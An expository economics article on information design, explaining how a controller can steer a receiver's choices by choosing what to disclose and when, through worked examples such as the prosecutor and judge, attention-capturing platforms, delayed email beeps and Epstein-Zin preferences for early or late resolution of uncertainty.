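# Controlling information to steer agents that care how and when uncertainty resolves

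## What it means to control disclosure and to care how uncertainty resolves

Information design is a branch of economics that studies how one party, the controller, can influence another, the receiver, by deciding what she observes and when. The controller affects her choice only through what she knows when she makes it, without paying her, threatening her or changing the odds she faces. Schools do this when they decide how finely to grade, and regulators do it when they write disclosure rules. In their survey of the field in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Bergemann and Morris describe its literal form as a designer who can commit to whichever information structure is best from her own perspective.

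Most of this literature assumes that the receiver cares only about what happens in the end. Many people also care how and when they find out. They may want the news now, want to wait until it is certain, or enjoy not knowing for a while. A controller can sometimes change such a receiver's choices with information that is of no practical use to the receiver.

### One gamble, disclosed in three ways

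*The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a person picks one of three closed boxes, exactly one of which contains $10. She keeps whatever is in her box, and nothing she does afterwards can change the contents. The experimenter can open all the boxes right away, open them all at the end of a waiting period, or leave her box closed and open the other two one at a time, the first midway through the wait and the second at the end.

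| Disclosure | Her chance of having won: before, midway, at the end | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, early | 1/3, 1, 1 | 1 time in 3 |
| | 1/3, 0, 0 | 2 times in 3 |
| All at once, at the end | 1/3, 1/3, 1 | 1 time in 3 |
| | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 2 times in 3 |
| Box by box | 1/3, 1/2, 1 | 1 time in 3 |
| | 1/3, 1/2, 0 | 1 time in 3 |
| | 1/3, 0, 0 | 1 time in 3 |

She wins $10 with probability 1/3 in every version, so someone who cares only about the money has no reason to prefer one version to another. Someone who hates waiting wants the boxes open early, and someone who likes to keep her hopes up may want them shut. These tastes can also combine in one person. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, imagines an anxious student who wants her exam grade as soon as possible but would rather wait than hear it question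 by question.

### States, signals and commitment

The *state* is the fact the receiver does not know, here the location of the prize. A *belief* assigns a probability to each possible state. The receiver starts with a *prior* belief and has a *posterior* belief after observing a *signal*. A signal is anything she observes that may bear on the state, such as an open box, a lab report, or the absence of a phone call.

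A *disclosure policy* is a rule that the controller fixes in advance for which signal to send in each state and at each date. The rule may involve chance. In the one-period model of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), it consists of a set of possible signals and, for each state, a probability distribution over that set. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) extends this to many periods with a policy that specifies such a rule for every date and every belief the receiver might hold by then.

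*Commitment* is the controller's ability to bind itself to the policy before it learns the state. The receiver knows the policy, observes the signal and updates her belief by Bayes's rule. Economists call influence under these conditions *Bayesian persuasion*. The controller may choose an uninformative policy, but it cannot hide or falsify the signal that the policy produces.

Commitment is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings that come close to it. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to hand over material evidence that favors the accused. Medical researchers must register a trial before they enroll anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, observe that a regulator can also commit, because it writes its rules without knowing any particular case. Where the controller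 cannot commit, the model still gives an upper bound on its gain, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the controller gains at least as much with commitment as in any other form of communication with the same receiver.

### Beliefs must average out to the prior

Whatever policy a controller chooses, a Bayesian receiver's possible posterior beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior. In the box-by-box version, her chance of winning rises to 1/2 with probability 2/3 and falls to 0 with probability 1/3, and 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, which is the prior. If she expected to be more optimistic tomorrow, on average, she would already have grounds to be more optimistic today. Over several dates the same property holds at each step, which makes the sequence of beliefs a *martingale*.

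Nobody can therefore deliver only good news. Suppose an experimenter tells winners early and tells losers nothing until the end. A receiver who knows this policy and hears nothing concludes that she has lost, so her chance drops from 1/3 to 0. Telling only some of the winners makes silence less discouraging, but silence still lowers her chance. If the experimenter tells half of the winners, chosen at random, she hears an announcement with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 5/6. Undisclosed wins have probability 1/6, so after silence her chance is (1/6) ÷ (5/6) = 1/5. This is still below 1/3, and her average chance remains 1/3: 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/3. Lipnowski and Mathevet make the same point about a patient who wants to hear from her doctor only if she is healthy.

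Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the controller can achieve any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. In their construction, the controller produces a belief with probability t by sending the matching signal in each state with probability t × (that belief's probability for the state) ÷ (the prior probability of the state). Ely and colleagues apply the result period by period, so choosing a disclosure policy amounts to choosing how beliefs will spread out over time.

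The averaging property also serves as a test of rationality. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to language-model agents. If one can predict which way an agent will next revise its beliefs from what it already knows, the agent has not used all of its information.

The number of steps might matter because the receiver updates incorrectly. A Bayesian ends up with the same final belief whether evidence arrives in one piece or two. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) examines receivers who systematically distort the Bayesian answer. It ties the controller's indifference between one-step and step-by-step persuasion to whether the distortion is "divisible", which roughly means that updating twice leads to the same belief as updating once. A receiver who updates correctly can still care about the number of steps, and such preferences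 need a separate treatment.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example of Bayesian persuasion comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow. A prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendant is guilty. A judge gets utility 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent, and 0 otherwise, so she convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by assumption she convicts. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report its full outcome.

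Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation fully reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a partly informative investigation that has two outcomes, one incriminating and one exonerating. Guilty defendants always get the incriminating outcome, and innocent defendants get it with probability 3/7.

Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and 70 are innocent. The incriminating outcome comes up for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. When the judge sees it, she correctly puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, so she acquits them. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

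He cannot do better than 60%. Her belief in guilt must be at least 0.5 whenever she convicts and at least 0 otherwise, so if she convicts in a fraction c of cases, her average belief is at least 0.5 × c. The averaging constraint requires that average to equal 0.3, so c is at most 0.6. Under the best policy, she is certain of innocence when she acquits, and her belief in guilt when she convicts is exactly 0.5, just enough for her to do so.

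Kamenica and Gentzkow generalize this with a graph of the controller's expected payoff against the receiver's belief. The most that any policy can achieve is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upward) that lies on or above this graph. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the belief is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. If the payoff graph is concave, the controller does best to disclose nothing, and if it is convex (bending upward throughout), to disclose everything.

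### Information the receiver can use, and information she cannot

The prosecutor has power because the judge still has a decision to make. Without that decision, disclosure would not matter to a standard receiver. Information is *non-instrumental* when no remaining choice can depend on it. Lipnowski and Mathevet give the example of a speaker who could find out, just before a seminar, whether his slides contain embarrassing typos. He can fix them if he has a computer at hand, but if his laptop is elsewhere, the information is non-instrumental and he may prefer not to know.

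An *expected-utility maximizer* ranks options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. Such an agent is indifferent to non-instrumental information. If winning $10 has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, a chance p of winning is worth p. Because this value is linear in p, its average over the beliefs the agent might come to hold equals its value at the average belief, which is always the prior. So each version of the box gamble is worth 1/3 to her, as is any other version the experimenter could design. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka, 2025) builds the same idea into its axioms, under which information has value only when it is instrumental to a choice, and so has none when the menu contains a single option.

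Now suppose she can sell her box. A buyer who cannot see the boxes offers $4 for whatever is in hers, and she can accept up to the midway point. She cares only about her average winnings. If all the boxes open at the end, she must decide while her chance is still 1/3. Keeping the box is worth $3.33, so she sells for $4. In the box-by-box version, she keeps the box if her chance rises to 1/2, which makes it worth $5, and sells if she learns that it is empty. Her average is 2/3 × $5 + 1/3 × $4 = $4.67. If all the boxes open early, she averages 1/3 × $10 + 2/3 × $4 = $6. Each belief p is now worth the larger of $4 and $10 times p. The graph of that value is flat and then bends upward, so spreading her beliefs around their average can raise but cannot lower her expected winnings.

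The statistician David Blackwell proved the general version. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls experiment A more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, a statistician with A can attain any expected losses attainable with B. He showed that A is more informative whenever someone who has seen its result could imitate B by adding noise, without knowing the state, and that the converse holds when there are two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that the two conditions are equivalent and removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

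A Bayesian expected-utility maximizer never loses by receiving more information, whatever she has to decide. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) points out that an agent who violates this result cannot be a Bayesian expected-utility maximizer. An example is someone who would pay to avoid seeing a free test result that she could use.

Never losing is a weak guarantee, as the judge's case shows. With no investigation, she acquits everyone and is right about 70 defendants in 100. Under the prosecutor's policy, she is right about all 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is again 70. The policy leaves her no better or worse off by her own standard, but it sends 30 guilty and 30 innocent people to prison.

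### Compound lotteries

An expected-utility maximizer's indifference to non-instrumental news depends on the *reduction* axiom. The box-by-box version is a *compound lottery*, or a lottery over lotteries: it gives a 2/3 chance of a ticket that pays $10 at even odds and a 1/3 chance of a ticket that pays nothing. The axiom requires an agent to multiply the probabilities across the stages and treat this as a 1/3 chance of $10. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) note in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* that without this axiom, agents may not be indifferent between compound lotteries that have the same final probabilities.

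Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, cites evidence that people do not always treat a compound lottery as equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities, as the reduction axiom requires. They do seem to respect *compound independence*, which says roughly that replacing one ticket inside a compound lottery with a ticket the agent prefers makes the whole lottery better. Reduction, compound independence and continuity together imply expected utility, so an agent with continuous preferences who departs from expected utility must violate reduction, compound independence or both.

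Dillenberger drops the assumption of reduction. His agent works backward, first replacing each second-stage ticket with its *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount she ranks equal to it, and then evaluating the first stage as if those amounts were the prizes. He also assumes that she does not care when the uncertainty resolves, as long as it all resolves at once.

Suppose our box-picker is averse to disappointment and gives losing double weight in any gamble between a prize and nothing. A chance p of a prize is then worth p/(2 − p) times the prize. If the boxes all open at once, early or late, she has a 1/3 chance of winning, so her box is worth 1/5 of $10, or $2.00. If they open one at a time, she has a 2/3 chance of reaching a stage where her odds are even. An even chance of $10 is worth 1/3 of $10, or $3.33, and a 2/3 chance of $3.33 is worth half of that, or $1.67. Before any box opens,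 someone offers her $1.80 for hers. She refuses if the controller has announced that the boxes will open together, and accepts if it has announced that they will open one at a time. The prize and the odds are the same in both cases, and none of the information would have helped her decide.

Real investors behave similarly. Dillenberger describes an experiment by Bellemare, Krause, Kröger and Zhang (2005) in which each participant had to commit in advance to investing the same amount in each of three periods. Some knew they would hear the result after every draw, and the others knew they would hear only the final yield. Those who expected frequent reports invested significantly less. People who simply dislike bad news along the way would presumably do the same, so this does not establish that the participants valued gambles as Dillenberger's model describes. He deliberately leaves open why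 anyone cares how uncertainty resolves.

### Four ways to care

Theories of agents who care how uncertainty resolves differ in what they assume the agent values. She may care about when she learns, as in the model of Kreps and Porteus (1978), where she values a gamble stage by stage, working back from the last. *Intrinsic Preference for Information* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 1998) generalizes that model to study agents who like information for its own sake. Or she may care about the belief she holds in the meantime, which can comfort or torment her whatever the outcome.

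*Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2020) uses a medical example to distinguish caring about when uncertainty resolves from caring about beliefs. A patient will get the result of a genetic screening on October 15. The screening works only in people who have a certain blood enzyme, and she can have the enzyme checked on October 8 or on the morning of the 15th. The enzyme alone reveals nothing about her health. If she cares only about her beliefs about her health, she is indifferent between the two dates. If she is a Kreps-Porteus agent, she may prefer the 8th, because she would learn a week earlier whether the screening will work.

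An agent may instead react to changes in her beliefs, with bad news hurting more than equally large good news pleases, as Kőszegi and Rabin (2009) propose. She may also enjoy these changes for their own sake, as a reader of mystery novels does. Ely and colleagues distinguish suspense, which depends on how much her belief is about to change, from surprise, which depends on how much it has just changed.

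## Steering an expected-utility maximizer through the timing of useful information

Timing can matter without any of these preferences. A receiver who cares only about outcomes, and not about when she learns them, will still give something up to get useful information before she has to make a decision. A controller that has such information can therefore reward her with it.

### Information as payment

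A shop owner must pick one of two suppliers in each of two years. One of them would earn her $100 in both years and the other nothing. She has no idea which is better, and the accounts that would show her arrive only after the last year. A consultant knows which is better, but he would like her to use his own delivery service instead, which would earn her a guaranteed $40 a year.

Left to herself, she picks a supplier at random and expects $50 a year. The consultant cannot persuade her with a hint, the way the prosecutor persuades the judge, because after any hint she still expects at least $50 from the more promising supplier. But he can promise to name the better supplier before she chooses next year if she uses his service this year. Accepting earns her $40 + $100 = $140, and refusing earns her an expected $50 + $50 = $100. She accepts, giving up $10 this year for information worth $50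 next year.

The promise works only because he stays silent if she refuses. If he would tell her anyway, refusing would earn her $50 + $100 = $150. He also offers more than he needs to. A tip that is right 60% of the time would bring her total to $40 + $60 = $100, which is just enough if she complies when indifferent. Alternatively, he could ask for more. Over six years, he could demand his service for the first five and name the better supplier before the sixth. She would then expect 5 × $40 + $100 = $300, the same as on her own.

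A controller can use information to reward compliance only if it can tell whether the agent complied. D'Antoni, Lehrer and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration*, study a taxpayer who does not know how well the authority enforces the law but can learn something about it by evading tax. If the authority observes what he did in the first period, or a good enough signal of it, it does best to withhold its information until the second period and disclose it then as a reward for complying. If it observes neither, he can evade, learn from the experience and still receive the disclosure, so the authority does best to disclose at the start and not promise any information later.

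### Paying in installments

In longer relationships, the controller can reward the receiver with information gradually. Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting over persistent information*, consider a controller that wants the receiver to take one particular action as often as possible and can influence her only by disclosing information. They show that an optimal policy is to recommend this action and, each time she complies, give her some information in the next period. The controller continues until she has learned the state or believes that the recommended action is best for her anyway.

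Their numerical example shows how much the form of the reward matters. The controller's favorite action always gives the receiver 1/2. The best alternative depends on the state, and gives her 1 in one state, which has probability 2/3, and 2 in the other. She averages 2/3 per period if she knows nothing and 4/3 if she knows the state. Each period counts half as much as the one before, and the controller's payoff is scaled so that permanent compliance would be worth 1.

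If the controller reveals everything after a fixed number of periods of compliance, it can get at most two periods, which are worth 3/4 to it. The receiver would not comply for three, but two leave her with more than she needs to be willing to comply. A lottery removes this surplus. After each period of compliance, the controller reveals the state with probability 1/4 and otherwise says nothing. The receiver is then just willing to comply, and the controller gets 4/5.

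It can do better still, because compliance lowers her payoff by 1/2 in the first state and by 3/2 in the second. Under the best policy, it sometimes tells her the truth when the state is the second one. While she hears no such news, she grows more confident that the state is the first, so a smaller reward is enough to keep her complying.

### Keeping someone waiting or working

The promise of useful information can also keep an agent waiting. Suppose a viewer is choosing between two products, one worth $20 to her and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the valuable one. Waiting costs her $1 a minute. She expects $10 if she chooses now and $20 if she first learns which product is which, so she will wait up to ten minutes for the answer. A platform that earns money from her attention can keep her for exactly ten minutes by revealing the answer only then. It can also reveal the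 answer with probability 1/10 at the end of each minute, which keeps her for ten minutes on average, though the actual wait could be one minute or forty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022), in *Attention Capture*, prove that the platform should give full information at a fixed time if each additional minute is worth less to it than the last, and at a random time if each is worth more. They liken the random policy to a run of unskippable advertisements. After each one, the viewer either gets what she came for or sees another advertisement. She can't recover the time she has already spent, so she has as much reason to stay as before. Hébert and Zhong (2026), in *Engagement Maximization*, reach a similar policy for a user who can process only a limited amount of information at a time, in which the platform sends rare but decisive signals.

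Liu (2021), in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, applies this logic to work. A lab head knows whether a project would do much for a postdoc's career, and she wants him to keep working on it. If she speaks only at the start, she does best to make him just confident enough to begin. If she instead waits until a later date, he works until then even if the project is poor, but she has to tell him more at that date to make the wait worthwhile for him, so he is more likely to abandon a poor project afterward. Delay therefore gets her more effort early on and less later. If he learns nothing about the project from the passage of time, delay benefits her only if she is less patient than he is. In that case, she should delay as long as he will tolerate and then reveal everything at once.

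Delay also helps her when good projects tend to finish sooner than poor ones. Each month without a result then discourages the postdoc, and the effect of early encouragement fades. Liu shows that in this case disclosure over time always beats a single early disclosure. A patient lab head should reveal the truth at a random time, with a rate that exactly offsets the postdoc's growing pessimism. Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024), in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, also find that when both sides start with the same beliefs, timing depends on their relative patience. A less patient controller discloses late and abruptly, while a less patient receiver gets information gradually.

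### Promises the controller would rather break

The ten-minute promise is weak because the answer is still worth $10 to the viewer when the ten minutes are up. The platform could then ask for ten more minutes, and she would have no reason to refuse. If she foresees this, she will not start waiting. The random policy is safer because she is indifferent between staying and leaving at every minute, and the platform has nothing more to extract.

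A platform that prefers the fixed time can also make its promise credible by giving her some of the information along the way. After t minutes of silence, she would expect $20 less the cost of the remaining wait, or $10 + t. To make leaving equally attractive, the platform has to raise her confidence in one of the products by five percentage points a minute, so that it reaches 55% after one minute, 75% after five, and 100% after ten. Her expected future belief must still equal her current belief, so the favorite sometimes changes. Between the first minute and the second, her confidence in the current favorite rises to 60% with probability 3/4, and with probability 1/4 she becomes 60% confident in the other product. If the platform tries to stall at minute nine, she is already 95% sure and would wait at most one more minute for the full answer.

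Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a modification always exists in their setting. The controller must still report each signal honestly, but it does not need to commit to future disclosures. Unlike a manager, who can withdraw a promised bonus, the controller cannot make the viewer forget what she has learned.

*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) extends this to a controller that cares both when the receiver decides and what she chooses. A controller that can commit to future disclosures needs to send only one message, "wait", until the moment it wants her to decide. If she would wait after each of several messages, she would also wait if the controller merged them into one, because knowing less makes deciding now less attractive. A controller that cannot commit should instead split "wait" into informative messages that leave her indifferent between waiting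 and deciding. It then achieves everything that it could have achieved with commitment.

Their example of moving goalposts, which restates a model by Ely and Szydlowski (2020), illustrates both principles. A worker earns a reward of 2.5 for finishing a task. Each unit of time she works lowers her payoff by 1, and she discounts the future. The task takes 1 unit of time if it is easy, which has probability 0.2, and 2 units if it is hard. She would never start a task she knew was hard, but after 0.75 units of work she would rather finish it than quit. If the controller says nothing, she does not start. If it tells her the task's difficulty immediately, she completes only the easy tasks, 20% of the total.

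With probability 0.7, the best policy tells her at the start that the task is hard, and she quits. Otherwise, the odds are two to one that the task is easy, just enough for her to begin. At 0.75 the controller reveals the truth, and if the task is hard, she finishes it anyway. She completes 30% of tasks, and a third of those are hard ones she would have turned down had she known at the start.

At 0.75, however, the controller would rather say nothing, since a worker who still hopes that the task is easy will continue without news. Koh and colleagues solve this problem by "inching" the goalposts instead of "teleporting" them. If the task is easy, the controller reveals this at a random moment between 0 and 0.75. A worker who hears nothing gradually becomes convinced that her task is hard, but at each moment she has already put in just enough effort to make continuing worthwhile. She does the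 same amount of work as before, and the controller never gains by breaking its promise.

### Choosing the decision along with its date

A controller that cares about both when the agent decides and what it decides can link the two. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with the prosecutor in a trial that unfolds over time. He always wants a conviction, but the evidence he should look for depends on what he gains from delay. If publicity makes a conviction more valuable the longer the trial lasts, he should look for conclusive evidence of innocence. If he finds it, the trial ends early in an acquittal. If he doesn't, the jury grows steadily more suspicious and convicts at the end, when a conviction is worth most to him. If delay instead gives him a chance of a plea bargain, he should look for conclusive evidence of guilt and settle for the plea if the search takes too long.

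In another application, a central bank wants investors to delay investing in a boom and to invest sooner in a slump. It cannot just tell them to wait, because they would infer that times are good and invest at once. The best policy reveals moderate conditions first and extreme ones last, so the longer investors hear nothing, the more they believe that conditions are either very good or very bad. Koh and colleagues liken this to March 2020, when the Federal Reserve withheld its economic projections. This is weak evidence for the model, since a central bank that could not predict the pandemic's effects might also have withheld them.

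### Full transparency with a well-chosen end

Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, describe a case in which the controller should reveal everything, unlike the earlier cases, where it gained by holding information back. A company collects evidence about a drug over time, and a regulator approves the drug if she is sufficiently confident that it works. The company can blur the evidence with random noise and choose when to stop collecting it, and delay costs the company more and more as time goes on. Urgun and Whitmeyer prove that the company should never add noise, and that it should stop as soon as the regulator's belief reaches the approval threshold or falls so low that continuing is no longer worth the cost.

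Noise does not help the company, because whatever two end points it has in mind, the regulator's belief reaches one of them sooner without noise. The company can influence the regulator enough by choosing when to stop. If the regulator starts at 0.3 and approves at 0.5, and the company gives up at 0.1, the averaging constraint implies that the company wins approval half the time: 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.3. The lower the belief at which it gives up, the closer its chance of approval gets to the 60% that the prosecutor achieves. If delay is more costly, the company gives up sooner and wins less often.

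The result holds even if the company cannot commit in advance, or if the regulator can end the process herself. It depends on the company wanting a quick approval, there being only two states, and the regulator following a simple cutoff. The consultant has a different problem, since full transparency would remove the only reward he can offer. A rule requiring the company to hand over all its data would not weaken it, because it already does so voluntarily. A rule that also fixed the length of the trial in advance would take away the company's influence.

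### Truthful reports at convenient moments

A controller who cannot say anything false or vague may still be able to decide when to report. In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) considers a worker who stops to check her e-mail once she thinks it likely enough that a message has arrived. Her employer wants her to keep working and controls the notification sound.

Suppose messages arrive once an hour on average, and she checks when the probability that one is waiting exceeds 1/2. Without notifications, she checks after about 42 minutes. If the computer beeps as soon as a message arrives, she works for an hour on average, since she can infer from silence that there is nothing to read. If it instead beeps 41 minutes after the message arrives, she can infer from silence only that no message arrived more than 41 minutes ago. The probability that one has arrived since then is just under 1/2, so she keeps working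 until the beep, which comes after 101 minutes on average. She knows about the delay and draws the right conclusion from the silence at every moment.

The worker in *Beeps* does not look ahead. She acts only on what she believes today, so the controller cannot use the promise of information tomorrow as a reward. This also simplifies the controller's problem. As *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) explains, the controller needs to track only her current belief, and each signal has to balance influencing her now against being able to influence her later.

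*Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) studies a firm whose business switches between good and bad at random. The firm must report truthfully, but it can report more often in one condition than in the other, within a total budget. Investors either take the latest report as the current state or ignore the reports. The firm should report bad news just often enough that investors do not ignore its reports, and spend the rest of its budget on good news.

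Suppose that a bad spell turns good at a rate of once a year and a good spell turns bad at a rate of twice a year, so that business is good a third of the time. Investors who ignore the firm would always assume that business is bad, and they would be right two-thirds of the time. If the firm has a budget of ten, the formulas give a rate of one report per year for bad news and nine for good news. Investors who follow the reports then believe 60% of the time that business is good, and they are still right exactly two-thirds of the time.

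But these investors ignore silence, unlike the worker in *Beeps*. When good news arrives nine times as fast as bad, a few months without a report suggest that the news is bad. Gundogan and Bastopcu acknowledge that a fully Bayesian receiver would notice this and change her estimate between reports, which would weaken the firm's influence over her. Their figures therefore overstate how far timing alone could steer an expected-utility maximizer who updates correctly.

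### What the date of disclosure cannot do

Promising a decision-maker information later can give her a reason to wait, but never a reason to act sooner. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov find that an adviser who wants her to wait does best by committing to tell her everything after a delay. An adviser who wants her to act early would like to commit to silence, so that she has nothing to wait for. If he cannot, he ends up disclosing immediately, which hurts him.

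The receiver's option to refuse also limits the price. The shop owner can always turn the consultant down and expect $50 a year, so she won't accept a promise that leaves her with less than that on average. At most, he can take the full value of his information for her remaining choices.

That value falls to zero once the agent has made her last choice. After the shop owner signs her final contract, the consultant's answer is non-instrumental, so she would pay nothing to hear it or to change when it arrives.

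## Preferences for early or late resolution

Some people in the shop owner's position would still pay to hear the consultant's answer now or to delay it. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, built the standard model of such people. Economists call the stage-by-stage preferences in this model *recursive*.

### One gamble, two dates

On Monday a receiver chooses between a safe $60 and a gamble that pays $100 or nothing with equal odds. Either way, she is paid on Friday. The controller has already announced whether it will disclose the gamble's result on Tuesday or on Friday. If the receiver learns the result on Tuesday, she can't act on it before Friday.

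For simplicity, let each dollar be worth one unit of utility. In the two-stage version of the model, as presented in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2015), the receiver has expected utility x on Tuesday, after any news has come. On Monday she applies an increasing function φ to each value x might take and averages the results. If φ is a straight line, she is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer and does not care when the uncertainty resolves. Suppose instead that φ(x) = x²/100.

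| Option | x on Tuesday | Average of φ(x) | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, result on Tuesday | 100 or 0 | 50 | $70.71 |
| Gamble, result on Friday | 50 | 25 | $50 |
| Safe option | 60 | 36 | $60 |

She takes the gamble if the controller promises the result on Tuesday, but takes the safe $60 if it promises the result on Friday, even though the prize and the odds are the same.

Her preference follows from the shape of φ. Early disclosure gives her the average of φ(100) and φ(0), which lies on the straight line between those two points of the curve. Late disclosure gives her φ(50), which is below that line when φ is convex, so she prefers to learn early. A receiver with a concave φ prefers to learn late because the curve lies above the line.

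A hint on Tuesday may not be enough to make her choose the gamble. Suppose the controller sends a signal that is equally likely to raise her chance of winning to p or lower it to 1 − p. The gamble then scores 50 × [p² + (1 − p)²], which is more than the safe option's 36 only if p is above about 83%. At 75% it scores 31.25, so she takes the $60. A controller with its own stake in her choice can use the same φ to find the weakest signal that would lead her to gamble.

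With this φ, only the variance of her belief on Tuesday matters. It has to exceed 0.11, and full disclosure raises it to 0.25. The controller could also exceed 0.11 by telling 62% of the losers on Tuesday that they lost and making everyone else wait. Telling 62% of the winners instead would work equally well, because she only wants to know the outcome and doesn't prefer good news to bad.

A receiver whose φ is strictly convex prefers any informative signal on Tuesday to none. Dillenberger's anxious student wants her grade soon but would rather wait than hear it question by question, so her φ cannot be strictly convex.

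The receiver values a gamble with an average payoff of $50 at more than $70 because the example treats every dollar as equally useful, which the model does not require. If m dollars instead have utility 10√m and φ(x) = (x^1.5)/10, the gamble is worth $25 to her with late disclosure and about $39.70 with early disclosure. She dislikes the risk in both cases, but she dislikes it more when she has to wait until Friday to learn the outcome.

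### A receiver who would rather wait

Now let φ(x) = 10√x, and lower the safe option to $40. If the result comes on Tuesday, the gamble scores 50, the same as a sure $25. If it comes on Friday, the gamble scores 70.7, the same as a sure $50. The safe option scores 63.2, so she accepts the gamble only if the controller promises to withhold the result until Friday.

The promise can be imperfect. If a leak on Tuesday might raise her chance to p or lower it to 1 − p, she still takes the gamble as long as p is below 90%.

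### Adding consumption along the way

Most applications use a version by Epstein and Zin (1989), in which the agent consumes something in every period. At each date she first reduces her uncertain future utility V to a certainty equivalent M, and then combines M with today's consumption c:

M = (average of V^α)^(1/α)

U^ρ = (1 − β) × c^ρ + β × M^ρ

The weight β measures how much the agent values the future. Her *relative risk aversion* is 1 − α, and 1/(1 − ρ) is her *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, a measure of how readily she accepts more consumption at one date in exchange for less at another. Ordinary expected utility requires α and ρ to be equal, so anyone who dislikes risk must also dislike uneven consumption over time. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) restates the rule for timing using these two measures. The agent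 prefers early resolution if her risk aversion exceeds 1 divided by her elasticity of substitution, and late resolution if it is lower.

A two-year example shows where the rule comes from. An agent will consume 100 in year 1 and either 100 or 25 in year 2, with equal odds. She weights the two years equally and her elasticity is 1, so the formula gives a known pair of amounts a value equal to the square root of their product. Her risk aversion is 2, so M is the harmonic mean.

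If she learns the outcome at the start of year 1, she faces an even chance of a life worth 100 or one worth √(100 × 25) = 50, which she values at the harmonic mean, 66.7. If she learns it only in year 2, she values the gamble between 100 and 25 at its harmonic mean, 40, and combines that with the 100 from year 1 to get √(100 × 40) = 63.2. She would give up about 5% of her consumption in both years to learn early.

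With early news, she combines each outcome with her secure first year before she weighs the risk, so she compares 100 with 50 instead of 100 with 25. The narrower gap matters more to her the more risk-averse she is. If her risk aversion were 1, early and late news would both be worth 70.7 to her. If it were 0, she would prefer late news, which would be worth 79.1 compared with 75 for early news.

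In *An Arrow-Pratt Theory of Preference for Early Resolution of Uncertainty*, Ai, Bansal and colleagues (2024) relate this to the two-stage model by combining today's consumption, discounting and the risk adjustment into a single function. The agent prefers early resolution if that function is convex. The notation in this literature is easy to misread. In *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, for example, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024) use φ for the risk adjustment alone, and their φ is concave for an Epstein-Zin agent who prefers to learn early.

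Ai and colleagues also approximate the value of early news as half the variance of the utility that the news reveals, multiplied by an elasticity that measures how strongly the agent prefers to know. The elasticity shrinks toward zero as a period gets shorter, so moving an announcement forward by a day should do very little for such an agent, even if she would pay a lot to move it forward by ten years.

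### How much would she pay?

Financial economists adopted these preferences to explain why stocks return so much more than safe bonds. In the long-run risk model of Bansal and Yaron (2004), consumption growth has a small component that changes slowly, so a bad month may be the start of many bad years. The model needs a risk aversion of around 10 and an elasticity of 1.5 to match market data. These values imply a preference for early resolution, since 10 is far above 1/1.5.

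In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) used these numbers to calculate the agent's timing premium. This is the fraction of her present and future consumption that she would give up to have all her risk resolved next month, even though she could not act on what she learned.

| How consumption behaves | Risk aversion | Elasticity | Timing premium |
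|---|---|---|---|
| Growth independent from month to month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| The same | 5 | 1.5 | 4.3% |
| The same | 2 | 0.2 | −0.9% |
| Slow-moving growth, steady volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 29% |
| Slow-moving growth, changing volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Rare disasters, constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, slowly changing probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

The negative entry is for an agent who would give up consumption to learn late. Most of the large values are due to persistence, because early news then resolves much of the uncertainty about the rest of the agent's life. In the model with changing volatility, the agent would give up 57% of her consumption to eliminate the risk, and more than half that much just to learn the outcome early.

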